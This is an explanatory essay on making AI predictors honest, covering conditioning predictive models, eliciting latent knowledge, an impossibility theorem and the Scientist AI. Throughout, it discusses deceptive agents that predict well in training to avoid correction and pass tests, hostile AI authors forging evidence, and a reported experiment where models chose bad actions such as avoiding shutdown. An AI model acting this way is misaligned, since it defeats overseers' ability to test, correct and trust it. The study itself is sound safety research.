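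The switching mechanism could deceive users even if every character were honest. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to be well informed but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write as an Alice who lies, or to write as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know who won and Alice never answers the question, but the user still gets a false impression of what the system can tell them. A developer who checked only whether the character believes its answer would find nothing wrong. To detect the deception, they would have to compare the answer with what the same network writes in other contexts.

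## Conditioning predictive models: using a forecaster of text safely

If a base model continues a text as its likely author would, a user can try to choose the author by writing the opening of a document that a capable and trustworthy person might have written. The model then forecasts the rest instead of giving its own advice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) builds a safety plan on this idea. Its main example is research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend.

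### The camera

Hubinger and colleagues compare a language model to a program that predicts what a camera will show. They use "camera" to mean any process that turns the world into data. A language model's camera includes the people who write, the websites that publish their work, and the software that collects and filters the pages and splits them into tokens. The comparison comes from research on eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to reveal what it has inferred about the world. In the standard example, a camera watches a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and covers the lens with a screen that shows the diamond still in place, the correct forecast of the camera's image is an undisturbed diamond.

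A prompt serves as an observation that the camera has shown certain words. A good predictor infers which states of the world probably produced those words, then predicts what the camera would show next. The inference depends on the information the model already has. If a text reports that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him may infer that he has gone home to his family. If the model's information includes the fact that he grew up there, it may instead infer that there has been an earthquake.

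Hubinger and colleagues call such a prompt an observation conditional. The user can supply the observation that the camera shows a diamond, but not the fact that the diamond is in the vault. Likewise, typing "New York Times" above an article adds only the observation that the article carries those words, which a parody might also carry. If developers recorded each page's web address and date in the training text, a user could supply those as stronger evidence, though people can still forge or mislabel them.

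### What the plan needs from honesty

The plan works only if the model predicts sincerely. Its probabilities must be its best estimate of what the camera would show, and it must not shade them to influence the reader or to make later predictions easier. A sincere forecast can still contain false statements. If a careful engineer would probably have made a certain mistake in her report, a good forecast of the report includes that mistake. The accuracy of the text therefore depends on the predicted author as well as the forecast, and the user must be able to trust both.

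Conditioning a predictive model requires less of the scoring rule than the oracle proposals did, because the rule only has to produce good forecasts of text, not honest answers.

A sincere forecast can even contain false statements about the model itself. If a model predicts what a helpful human assistant would say and a user asks whether it is human, it will output "yes", because that is what the human would answer. Hubinger and colleagues regard this as an obstacle to building assistants this way. They suggest predicting what a human pretending to be an AI would say, or having a second model rewrite the answers.

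Sincere forecasts would not be enough for choosing actions. An operator who always took the action forecast to put the most happy people on camera might pick one that only made people look happy. The plan therefore concentrates on documents that are useful to read, because the user doesn't need to know everything outside the camera's view to use them.

### A research report from the future

Hubinger and colleagues tried a simple version with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model generated text saying that unfortunately there was no single solution. This is a reasonable forecast, since a document with that title probably doesn't contain one. When they presented the same heading as the title of a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model generated an introduction announcing a full solution.

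The new heading changed the predicted document, but the model may have only predicted what a report claiming success would say. The model had also been post-trained, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Adding ARC's name didn't seem to work with an earlier base model.

A more ambitious user might prompt the model with the opening of a report, dated 2040, that announces a complete solution. The model's training text ends long before then, so its forecast depends on how it represents the process that collected that text. If that process could still be running in 2040, the report may be genuine. If it stopped when the training text ended, someone must have written the report earlier and given it a false date.

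Hubinger and colleagues' best guess was that models of the time usually did the latter. One version of GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper articles inauthentic when they were dated after 2022 but accepted the same articles with earlier dates. This evidence is weak because the judgments were erratic. The model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept it when dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July.

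The model must also infer who wrote the report, and evidence that rules out one kind of author can make another more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that among texts with this title and date, 90% are fiction or speculation from before the training cut-off, 6% are genuine reports by human researchers, 3% are genuine reports by harmless AIs, and 1% come from an AI trying to mislead its readers.

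The user then adds a reliable web address and favourable reviews by known experts. Only one in a thousand of the fictional texts would come with such evidence, but half of the reports by humans and harmless AIs would. The deceptive AI's text would always come with it, because that AI would forge whatever readers look for. Finally, the user adds that the project took a week. This would be true of one in a hundred of the remaining human reports and one in ten of those by harmless AIs, while all the fictional and deceptive texts could include the claim.

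| What the prompt shows | Fiction | Human researchers | Harmless AI | Deceptive AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title and date | 90.0% | 6.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Evidence of authenticity added | 1.6% | 53.7% | 26.8% | 17.9% |
| One-week project added | 7.1% | 2.4% | 11.8% | 78.7% |

The web address and reviews nearly rule out fiction, but they also make the deceptive AI eighteen times as likely as before. The one-week claim then nearly rules out the human authors. A model that samples from the last row is still predicting sincerely, but its output will usually be its best forecast of a text designed to mislead.

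Hubinger and colleagues suggest ruling out fiction by adding observations that a joke would be unlikely to match, such as the report staying online for several days, not appearing on April 1st, and carrying cryptographically signed endorsements. To get real forecasts, developers could train the model on documents in chronological order, so that it always predicts later text from earlier text. They could also attach dates and web addresses to the training documents, but they would then have to keep those labels genuine.

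### When the likely author is an AI

As AI systems become stronger, it becomes more likely that an AI wrote any given impressive text. Similarly, an exceptionally strong chess game from 1990 was probably played by human champions, while one from 2022 was almost certainly played by a computer. When Hubinger and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write an article on the future of AI, the model credited the article to "an AI writer" at the end, although post-training may have biased it towards that answer.

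Using a model to predict what an AI would write is dangerous if that AI has bad aims. The model only needs to represent the possibility that such an AI exists and forecast what it would write, so the danger arises even if no such AI exists and the model isn't superhuman. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to a human researcher who does her best to write exactly what a hostile superintelligence would write. Her advice would be unsafe to follow even though she is only human.

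The danger could also make the plan useless. Predicting future research is fairly safe if hostile AIs are unlikely to arise, but then there is less need for it. If they are likely to arise, they may well have written the predicted research. The plan reduces the overall risk only if users can find prompts that make hostile authors less likely than they are in the real future.

One remedy is to describe a world in which powerful AI is improbable. The prompt might contain news that a disaster has destroyed computer chip factories, or that some alignment researchers have survived a nuclear war and carried on working. The user describes these hypothetical events only to read what the researchers would write afterwards.

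There is a limit to how improbable a world the user can describe before faked evidence becomes the likelier explanation. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to the possibility that a hostile AI already exists and can fake any evidence. If the user describes events with a probability of 1 in a million, the hostile AI is a hundred times as likely an explanation as the events. Hubinger and colleagues note that this assumption is too pessimistic. A real AI wouldn't know every prompt in advance or be able to fake every observation perfectly, so the user could describe somewhat less probable events, but some limit would remain.

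*Conditioning Predictive Models* also considers changing the training text. A model trained only on older documents would assign less probability to AI authors, but it would have less to learn from. Developers could instead remove everything that AIs wrote, in the hope that the model learns that such text never appears in its data. A few missed documents would contradict that, and a hostile AI could still influence what people write.

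Dividing a large question into smaller ones makes each request more plausible. But if each answer has an independent 1% chance of coming from a hostile AI, a hundred answers have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. The risk need not grow with the number of answers if the model already assigns a probability of 0 or 1 to such AIs existing, because then either all the answers are safe or none are. Feeding each answer into the next prompt would be worse, because a year's worth of research appearing overnight suggests that an AI wrote it.

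The simplest remedy, which Hubinger and colleagues recommend, is never to request work beyond the model's ability, since such requests make the model more likely to predict an AI author without improving the answer. They accept that the method cannot safely produce anything beyond what some group of people could achieve. They hope that research up to that level would be enough to help align the more powerful systems that follow.

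### Prompts, copies and simulations

If a prompt is improbable enough, the best explanation may be that somebody typed it into a language model. A sincere predictor might then extend the prompt and never begin the report it was meant to elicit. If the model recognises its own earlier writing, it may predict its own output, and then whatever it outputs is correct. This resembles a self-confirming forecast, except that any forecast would confirm itself.

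Disguising the prompts is unlikely to work for long, because recognising a fake can be easier than making a convincing one, just as checking a number's factors can be easier than finding them. Hubinger and colleagues therefore hope that training produces a model that treats every prompt as if it had appeared in the training text. They expect developers to work on this for commercial reasons, since a model that only predicts the rest of a user's prompt isn't worth much.

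*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a more worrying case, in which a model infers that its data come from a simulation. Whoever ran the simulation could make anything happen next, so a hostile AI might influence the model's forecasts by running many such simulations. No prompt can exclude this, because everything in the prompt could appear in the simulation too. The model would have to represent its "camera", the process that supplies its data, as one particular physical process, and developers would probably need to inspect the model's internal workings to confirm this.

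### Why low loss leaves the motive open

All these remedies assume that the model is a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues list nine accounts of what a language model might be doing. They set aside four because they expect none to explain human-level performance: a loose collection of rules of thumb, a model of which tokens follow which, a simulator of one person at a time, and an agent that pursues a substitute for accuracy, such as grammatical correctness. For example, a model can't predict one person's writing well without representing the surroundings that the person is reacting to.

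The other five could all predict the training text well, but they might behave differently afterwards:

| Account | What it keeps track of | What it might do after training |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that minimises its log loss | Which documents are in the training set | Give the output that would have scored best in training |
| Agent that maximises long-run accuracy | All the predictions it will have to make | Sacrifice one forecast to make later ones easier |
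| Deceptive agent | Progress towards its own aim, such as making paperclips | Pursue that aim |
| General inductor | Every process that could have produced its data | Predict what a simulation would show |
| Predictor with a physical camera | The actual process that collected the text | Keep predicting that process |

Only the last meets the plan's requirements. The deceptive agent predicts accurately in training because a poor forecaster would be altered or replaced before it could pursue its aim.

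A strictly proper score cannot distinguish a sincere predictor from a deceptive agent on the training data if both report the true distribution in every training context, because their expected losses are the same. Strict propriety determines which report gets the best expected score, but the score does not depend on the reasons for the report.

The same is true of people. A weather forecaster on probation will earn the same scores whether she reports honestly because she wants a good score or because she wants to keep the job until her employer gives her the keys to the safe.

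Testing the model after training may not help either, since an agent that wants to pass the tests has a reason to predict well in them too. The plan also relies on forecasts about worlds that never existed, so nobody can check them against what happened.

### Whether prediction is the easiest goal to instil

If a sincere predictor and a deceptive agent would fit the training data equally well, the outcome depends on which of them training is more likely to find. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training is more likely to produce a sincere system when the intended goal is prediction than when it is almost any other goal, because prediction is so simple.

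Their measure of simplicity is how much a network must represent beyond the knowledge of the world that both a faithful and a deceptive system need. If developers want a system that satisfies human preferences, a faithful system must represent those preferences, or at least where to find them in its knowledge, and either may take a long description. A deceptive agent needs only some simple aim of its own, because it can work out during training what its developers want to see. For prediction, the faithful system's goal is also short to describe, so deception loses most of this advantage.

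The order in which a network learns may also matter. One way a network could become deceptive is by learning a rough substitute for the intended goal, then coming to understand its training before the substitute is corrected. It could then behave well to protect the substitute from correction. A simple goal such as prediction is more likely to be learned correctly before the network understands its training.

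The camera complicates the argument because a sincere predictor must represent which process it is predicting and how that process extends to new cases. The shortest option may be to consider every possible process, which leads back to simulations. "Do whatever gains the most power" might also be shorter than a description of the right camera, because an agent could work out the details when it needed them, but the agent would need its own way of measuring success. Hubinger and colleagues think that the comparison between these descriptions probably determines whether training favours the predictor or the agent, and they suggest collecting training text by a simple procedure to favour the predictor.

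This suggestion exposes a weakness in the argument, because it implies that a model trained on every page linked from popular posts on one website would be noticeably less likely to deceive than one trained on the usual mixture of sources. That is hard to believe, since a network probably doesn't store the procedure used to collect its training data as a single instruction whose length affects its motives. Nobody has measured the lengths being compared, and small differences could matter. If each extra bit halved the chance that training finds a given system, a ten-bit difference would change the odds by a factor of about a thousand.

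Two other arguments don't depend on comparing descriptions. Pretraining doesn't reward a model for sacrificing one prediction to gain something later, which a deceptive agent must be willing to do. Hubinger and colleagues also argue that predicting text gives a model little reason to develop situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and how it fits into the world. Without that understanding, a model can't deliberately deceive its trainers.

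Jacob Pfau, a reader, objected to the forum version of this argument in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, posting as evhub, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023). He expected situational awareness to become more useful as developers cleaned their training data more thoroughly, and thought the claim conflicted with the worry about simulations. Hubinger replied that awareness does matter in pretraining, but less than in training by reward, where a model acts directly in the world. He said it could help a model predict machine learning papers, the choices of the people who select its data, or its own output where that appears in the text.

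The reply weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because pretraining may only delay situational awareness. A good predictor of text also has to represent people who plan years ahead, and later training could put that planning ability to another use.

### After training by reward

Most people use models that have had further training, so the plan also depends on what that training does. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards answers that people prefer. Hubinger and colleagues define the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" as the claim that the trained model is still a predictor and the reward has only selected a condition, much as a prompt would. The formula for training on a reward with a penalty for moving away from the base model has the form of Bayes' rule, which supports the hypothesis, but they considered it uncertain.

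"Conditioning Predictive Models" describes two ways in which the hypothesis that reward training only conditions a base model could fail. First, to predict a helpful person, a base model represents that person's planning along with much else. Reward training might keep the planning and discard the rest, which would leave an agent. Second, the network must store the new condition itself, whereas a prompt supplies it from outside. If the condition is complicated, an agent that works out what will be rewarded might be simpler. Even if the hypothesis holds, a reward for helpful answers might select either "a helpful AI" or "an AI that is pretending to be helpful", and a user should trust the second much less.

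Reward also changes which errors are costly. Let H be the distribution of human text and M the model's distribution. Pretraining minimises the divergence of M from H, which is infinite if the model gives a probability of zero to something that people write. If people's approval reflects how likely they would be to write an answer, then rewarding approval is closer to minimising the divergence of H from M,

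Σ M(x) log [M(x) / H(x)]

which is large when the model writes things that people would not. Suppose people give two answers equally often. A model that always gives the same one has an infinite divergence by the first measure but only 0.69 nats by the second. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as a reason why rewarded models often settle on a narrow range of answers. Such a model may write only what people would write, and still no longer forecast how often they write it.

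### Evidence from 2026

If a model that writes as an AI is predicting a character, its behaviour should depend on how AIs are portrayed in its training text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with four base models of 6.9 billion parameters. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines as hostile, about 9% of the total. The other two learned from ordinary text plus a small share (about 1%) of invented documents about AIs facing important choices. The AIs in these documents behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

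The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in thousands of short scenarios. In each scenario, one action was bad but offered some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown. The table gives the share of bad choices.

| Training text | Scenarios like those in the invented documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
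| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that extended to scenarios the documents didn't cover, while the bad examples had a small effect limited to the scenarios they did cover. The experiment is therefore better evidence that favourable stories improve the predicted AI than that unfavourable ones harm it, although removing discussions of AI also helped.

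The benefit persisted after post-training. When a prompt also asked the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples now did better than the ordinary one too, perhaps because it had learned to recognise the behaviour that post-training discouraged. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once. The models were also small and answered two-choice questions, so the results don't show how a more capable model would act in a long task.

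The experiment suggests that developers using the 2023 plan can make a predicted AI author more trustworthy instead of trying to exclude AI authors.

There is also evidence that models still draw inferences about an author after further training. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use outdated names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as if writing in the 19th century. The new training had changed the apparent date of the speaker, as a heading might. Another model was trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, it replied in German, although its new training had included no examples of such replies.

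Another example shows why a predicted confession is poor evidence of a motive. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal. The model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, planned to conceal it, and gave the user an ordinary answer that didn't mention it. Paperclips are the stock example in stories of AI takeover, and the researchers think it extremely implausible that training gave the model this goal. The opening words implied that the speaker had a secret, so the model supplied a likely one.

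Tools that identify concepts in a base model's internal activity usually also work on the same model after post-training. This fits the conditioning hypothesis, but it would also be true of an agent that reused the predictor's machinery for a new purpose. The coin-toss experiment also showed that an assistant's preferences can distort its forecasts, which would not happen in a pure predictor. The evidence supports the weaker claim that rewarded models keep many habits of prediction, but users cannot assume that these models' probabilities are sincere.

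Tice and colleagues did not test the forms of reward training now common among leading developers, such as rewarding right answers to problems that a program can check. The 2023 plan assumed that later training mostly selects among abilities acquired in pretraining. If reward training also adds abilities, a developer who relied only on prediction would have to wait for a larger base model to be as useful as a reward-trained one, and the larger model might be more dangerous. Defenders of the plan can reply that developers will build larger models whether or not anyone follows the plan, so the dangers of prediction need study either way.

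A more practical difficulty is knowing which condition a prompt has imposed. If a user tries fifty headings and keeps the one that produces the most impressive report, she has added the condition that the text should impress her, which appears in none of the headings. This selects the output in much the same way as a reward would, and a deceptive author would be good at meeting that condition.

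## Training a predictor on claims about the world

To find out from a text predictor whether a bridge is safe, a user has to write a prompt that implies a competent, honest engineer is answering. Asking the predictor what it has inferred about the bridge would be simpler, but log loss doesn't directly reward a correct answer to that question.

### The vault and the reporter

The camera picture of language models comes from an example in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in which a program guards a diamond in a vault. The program considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out the one whose predicted video people like best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake even though the predicted video would look perfect.

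To forecast that video accurately, the predictor must somehow represent the fake, because the fake is why the camera still shows a diamond. Latent knowledge is information like this, which a predictor has inferred but its predictions don't show.

To extract this information, Christiano and colleagues consider giving the predictor a second output, called a reporter. The reporter draws on the same internal computation as the video forecast and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on cases they can judge, such as videos where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will also answer honestly in cases they can't judge.

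The reporter might learn to be a "direct translator", which converts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad. Or the reporter might learn to be a "human simulator", which infers what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video.

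Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so they have the same loss. When the video would fool a person, the translator reports the theft and the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the people who labelled the training videos made predictable mistakes, the simulator would have the lower loss, because it would reproduce those mistakes.

### Looking for better labels

Christiano and colleagues tried to find training data that would favour the translator. One idea is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer checks only for numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds none and concludes that nothing happened. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong, but one that imitates an observer who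 checks all hundred gets it right. Even the second reporter would miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

AI assistants might teach people the physics they need to label harder cases. But training a network may find useful patterns with much less computation than it takes to explain them in a way people can follow, so the predictor could still use patterns its judges don't understand. More speculatively, people could adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, even if they could never have discovered it themselves. But the best model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, in which case people couldn't use it to tell whether the diamond was there.

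Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. Their examples therefore show that a reporter could perform well on the training questions and still be a human simulator, but they don't show how often a reporter would become one.

### A theorem about training on answers

Friedl and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem. They draw each situation as a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means A affects B. In their weather example, arrows run from the sunshine to the instruments' readings, and from the readings to the program's answer. The reward depends on the answer and the readings, but not directly on the sunshine, which no instrument recorded.

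They use one diagram for the real world and another for the world as the program represents it. An answer is truthful if it gives the real value, and honest if it gives the value that is most probable given the program's own diagram and evidence. Suppose the program gives sunshine a probability of 40%, rain 35% and fog 25%. The honest answer is "sunny", even though the program puts the chance of other weather at 60%. A program that sampled its answer from these probabilities, as the forecaster does with her cards, would be dishonest 60% of the time.

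A football referee can make an honest mistake because he lacks information or because he misjudges the information he has. If he relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, he will occasionally make a wrong call. If his linesmen are perfect but he mistakenly thinks they have taken bribes, he will go wrong by ignoring them. Friedl and colleagues prove that when the available evidence settles the answer, a sufficiently capable program avoids both problems, and its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Rewarding true answers then also rewards honesty, as long as the developers can check the answers.

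Problems arise when labelers can't check the answers. For example, suppose a model learns from an engineer's verdicts to judge whether computer programs are correct. The engineer makes no mistakes on the simple programs used in training but would overlook a subtle bug.

| Program | Engineer's verdict | Honest model | Model that predicts the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple and correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
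| Simple with an obvious bug | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Complex with a subtle bug (not in training) | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

The theorem generalises this example. Suppose an evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method could produce any model that performs optimally on the training cases. Then training may produce a model that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare a model that aims to give the most probable answer with one that aims to match the evaluator. Both give the same answers in training, so both perform optimally there, but the second repeats the evaluator's mistakes outside training.

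Flawed feedback has a worse effect. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every fully capable model will reproduce them, because that earns the most reward. Random mistakes matter less, because if the engineer mislabels one program in ten at random, the best guess at the label is still the true verdict. But random mistakes would still distort a probability forecast trained with log loss, since the model would learn to give an obviously correct program only a 90% chance of being correct.

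Proper scoring rules give a forecaster an incentive to be honest only if the forecaster is rewarded for each report. Friedl and colleagues compare them to a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them, but only if the auctioneer hands it over to the winner. A user who questions a finished model usually can't reward an honest answer, so honesty has to carry over from training.

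### How much the theorem excludes

The paper's title, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, overstates its result. The theorem shows that developers can't be certain training will produce an honest model, but it doesn't estimate the chance of failure. It also depends heavily on the assumption that training is "indifferent", meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of the models that perform optimally on the training cases. Real training can favour some networks over others with equal loss, as the experiment with a's and b's showed. If developers knew that it favoured honest models, the theorem wouldn't apply.

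Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the model divide the world into the same variables, that every question refers clearly to one of these variables, and that the model is never mistaken about what it observes. These assumptions make the problem easier. Without them, it may be unclear what counts as an honest answer, for instance if a model has no variable that corresponds to "diamond".

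Developers could still look for evidence of honesty inside the network, or design training that favors an honest model over an equally accurate imitator. The Scientist AI is an attempt to design such training.

### Keeping "someone claimed x" apart from "x"

The Scientist AI's central predictor estimates the probability that a given statement is true. Bengio and colleagues require its training data to distinguish factual observations from communication acts. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A communication act records that a particular source said something, and where and when. Most ordinary text falls into this second category. For example, the data might correctly record that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward, even though that statement is false.

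Whether the Earth does accelerate upward is then a latent variable, which the predictor must infer. The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each statement given all the records. The calculation starts by assigning a prior probability to every possible causal account of the world, favouring shorter accounts. It then gives more weight to accounts under which the records are more likely. The posterior probability of a statement is the weighted average of its probabilities under these accounts.

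To see what this changes, suppose ten documents disagree about whether willow tea prevents colds. Seven are advertisements that say it does, and three are clinical trials that found no benefit. Advertisers would make the claim whether or not it was true. A trial reports a benefit 80% of the time if the tea works and 10% if it doesn't. The predictor initially assigns a 50% probability to the tea working.

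The advertisements are no evidence either way. The chance of three negative trials is 0.2³ = 0.008 if the tea works and 0.9³ = 0.729 if it doesn't. The posterior probability that it works is therefore 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.729), or about 1%. If future documents have the same mixture of sources, the predictor can answer the following questions:

| Question | Probability |
|---|---|
| Will the next advertisement say that the tea works? | 100% |
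| Will the next trial report a benefit? | 11% |
| Will the next document, of either kind, say that it works? | 73% |
| Does the tea work? | 1% |

Ordinary pretraining scores only predictions of what the documents contain, as in the first three rows. The Scientist AI can also be queried separately about the tea itself.

Since nobody observes whether the tea works, training can't compare that probability with an outcome. Instead, a component called the Explainer proposes unobserved statements that might account for the records. When a record contains a claim, one of these statements must be that the claim is true. Treating the three trials as unrelated, each with a 55% chance of finding no benefit, gives their results a loss of 1.79 nats. Letting one shared fact affect all three lowers the loss to 1.00 nats. The records can therefore train the predictor's estimate of a fact even though none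 of them establishes it.

Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that is zero when the predictor matches the posterior on every question and positive otherwise. Like the expected loss under a strictly proper scoring rule, this objective has a unique minimum, but the minimum is at the posterior instead of the distribution of text. They call a predictor honest if it is calibrated and doesn't adjust its answers based on the effects they would have. Such a predictor can still be wrong when the data are poor.

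Bengio and colleagues require records to be labelled but give no procedure for doing it. If one advertisement is mislabelled as a factual observation, the predictor will treat "willow tea prevents colds" as certain, and no number of trials can then lower its probability from 100%. The researchers expect such errors to be rare and suggest quality checks and greater caution. Labelling records as communication acts by default also helps, but someone must still decide which instruments, databases and experiments to trust.

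### Keeping consequences out of training

A predictor of facts could still gain from influencing them, as the forecaster of bank runs did. Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid any training signal that depends on what happens when people use the predictor's answers. Developers must train on a fixed set of records and can't choose between versions based on their results after release. This would prevent the company with two forecasting models from keeping the one whose predictions made bank runs easier to predict. Developers can still add later events to a future training set as ordinary records.

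The predictor can still forecast its own influence. It treats publishing an answer as an action and estimates what would follow, as it would for any other action. If there are several forecasts that would each come true if published, a separate program chooses among them by rules that people can inspect.

Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. If we swap possible futures that the prior treats as equally likely and leave the past unchanged, training should treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast affects which way it goes. A predictor that respects the symmetry between positive and negative numbers can't steer towards 5 from every starting point, because any pull towards 5 from one number must be matched by an equal pull towards −5 from its negative. It could still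 steer towards zero, because switching signs leaves zero unchanged.

The rule removes a reason for training to favour manipulation. A network might still acquire harmful behaviour by accident, so Bengio and colleagues add a separate safety argument.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

The argument assumes that a guardrail checks every answer before release and withholds it if, by the predictor's own estimate, the answer would raise the odds of a specified harm too much. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it with this guardrail would still raise the odds of that harm by more than a chosen limit, according to the ideal posterior.

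Bengio and colleagues group predictors into bands with similar training loss. They prove that at any point in training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are still random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction in any band. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band, and training raises that fraction at most a thousandfold, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. The proof averages over the bands, so the result depends entirely on whether C and R are small.

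To suggest why R might be tiny, they imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The chatbot could seriously harm 100 users, but only if the guardrail let through 100 dangerous messages to each of them. If one predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 mistakes would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

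Independence is a poor assumption here, because one misunderstanding can cause many mistakes. Suppose a predictor learned to interpret "harm" as "harm that a reviewer would notice". It would approve all 10,000 messages if each looked harmless on its own. If one predictor in a hundred had this misunderstanding, R would be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a systematic misinterpretation could be dangerous, but argue that it should be rare and that training does not directly favour it.

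Nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Researchers could train many networks and search for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, though a search that found none would not establish it. The argument also does not cover harm from human misuse or from hazards that the posterior itself does not reflect because the data are inadequate.

### What gives an unobserved claim its meaning

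Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to non-agentic systems like the Scientist AI. But the impossibility theorem doesn't apply if Bengio and colleagues' requirements are met in full. The theorem concerns training that doesn't distinguish between models with optimal results on the training cases, whereas Bengio and colleagues' objective has a single best predictor, even for questions whose answers nobody has observed. The prior then separates an honest predictor from an imitator, since both may fit the observed records equally well.

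This makes the meaning of the unobserved claims crucial. The willow tea example has a second solution that fits the three trials equally well, in which trials report a benefit 10% of the time if the tea works and 80% of the time if it doesn't. The loss on their results is still 1.00 nats, but the posterior probability that the tea works is now 99%. In effect, "the tea works" now means that it doesn't, and training only on records of these trials can't correct the reversal.

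A large body of data would contain much other evidence against a predictor that reversed the meaning of "works". Bengio and colleagues point out that the same words appear in claims, measurements, translations, contradictions and deductions. Such a predictor would need a special exception for tea, or would have to misread medicine in general, and the prior penalises the extra complexity. They call this semantic anchoring and present it as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether a predictor's answers change when a question about a fact becomes a question about what someone said.

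Anchoring is a convincing argument against a reversal but a weaker one against the human simulator. Suppose the predictor takes "x" to mean "careful experts would conclude x". Expert opinion is mostly consistent across translations and deductions, and it agrees with most measurements. It departs from the facts only where experts are systematically wrong, and there may be no observations that reveal those errors. This interpretation might also need little extra description, because a predictor of communication acts already has to represent what experts believe and could use that representation to answer questions about x.

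Bengio and colleagues can reply that facts explain more than opinions do. The state of the world affects both measurements and what people in many places come to believe, so a predictor that ignored it would need many separate explanations. This is a good reason for the predictor to represent facts somewhere, but it doesn't guarantee that a user's sentence will refer to that representation, because the same network can also represent experts' beliefs.

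They acknowledge that the design only partly solves the problem of latent knowledge. The Explainer has to state its reasons in words, and the predictor assigns a probability to each one, so people can examine both. But a network might represent something it can't put into words. It might also assign the right posterior probability to a statement while its internal activity carries information that never affects any answer.

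Friedl and colleagues assume that the model and its developers share the same variables, and show that even then honesty isn't certain. Bengio and colleagues specify an objective that would reward the right answers, but they have to assume that the variables acquire their intended meanings. The Scientist AI improves on text prediction by giving "x" and "someone claimed x" separate probabilities, but whether the probability for "x" is really about x remains an empirical question.

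### Attempts to build and test such a predictor

Bengio's organisation, LawZero, is developing the system. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip company NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components at scale. In November, Be Giant still described the honest AI as under construction and intended partly as a guardrail for other systems.

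Bengio and colleagues report no experiments in their paper, and they list tests of the labelling and of the predictor's caution as future work. They don't plan to start from an existing language model, but they suggest that retraining one on labelled records could show whether the approach improves reasoning and safety.

In a related experiment, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gives models summaries of biological studies and asks for the probability that a hypothesis is true. This tests how evidence changes a model's answer, which a Scientist AI would also need to get right. But the task is much simpler than a Scientist AI's, because the evidence is already condensed into structured summaries and half the hypotheses in every field are true. The paper notes that this even split may explain why calibration learned in one field carried over to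 others. With ordinary scientific literature, a predictor would also have to work out how common true hypotheses are and which reports are reliable.

### Reading truth from inside a network

According to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the most common way to investigate what a model has learned is to ask it what it thinks. A probe, usually a small classifier, instead uses the network's internal activity to estimate whether a statement is true. Because a probe uses more than the model's behaviour, the impossibility theorem does not apply to it.

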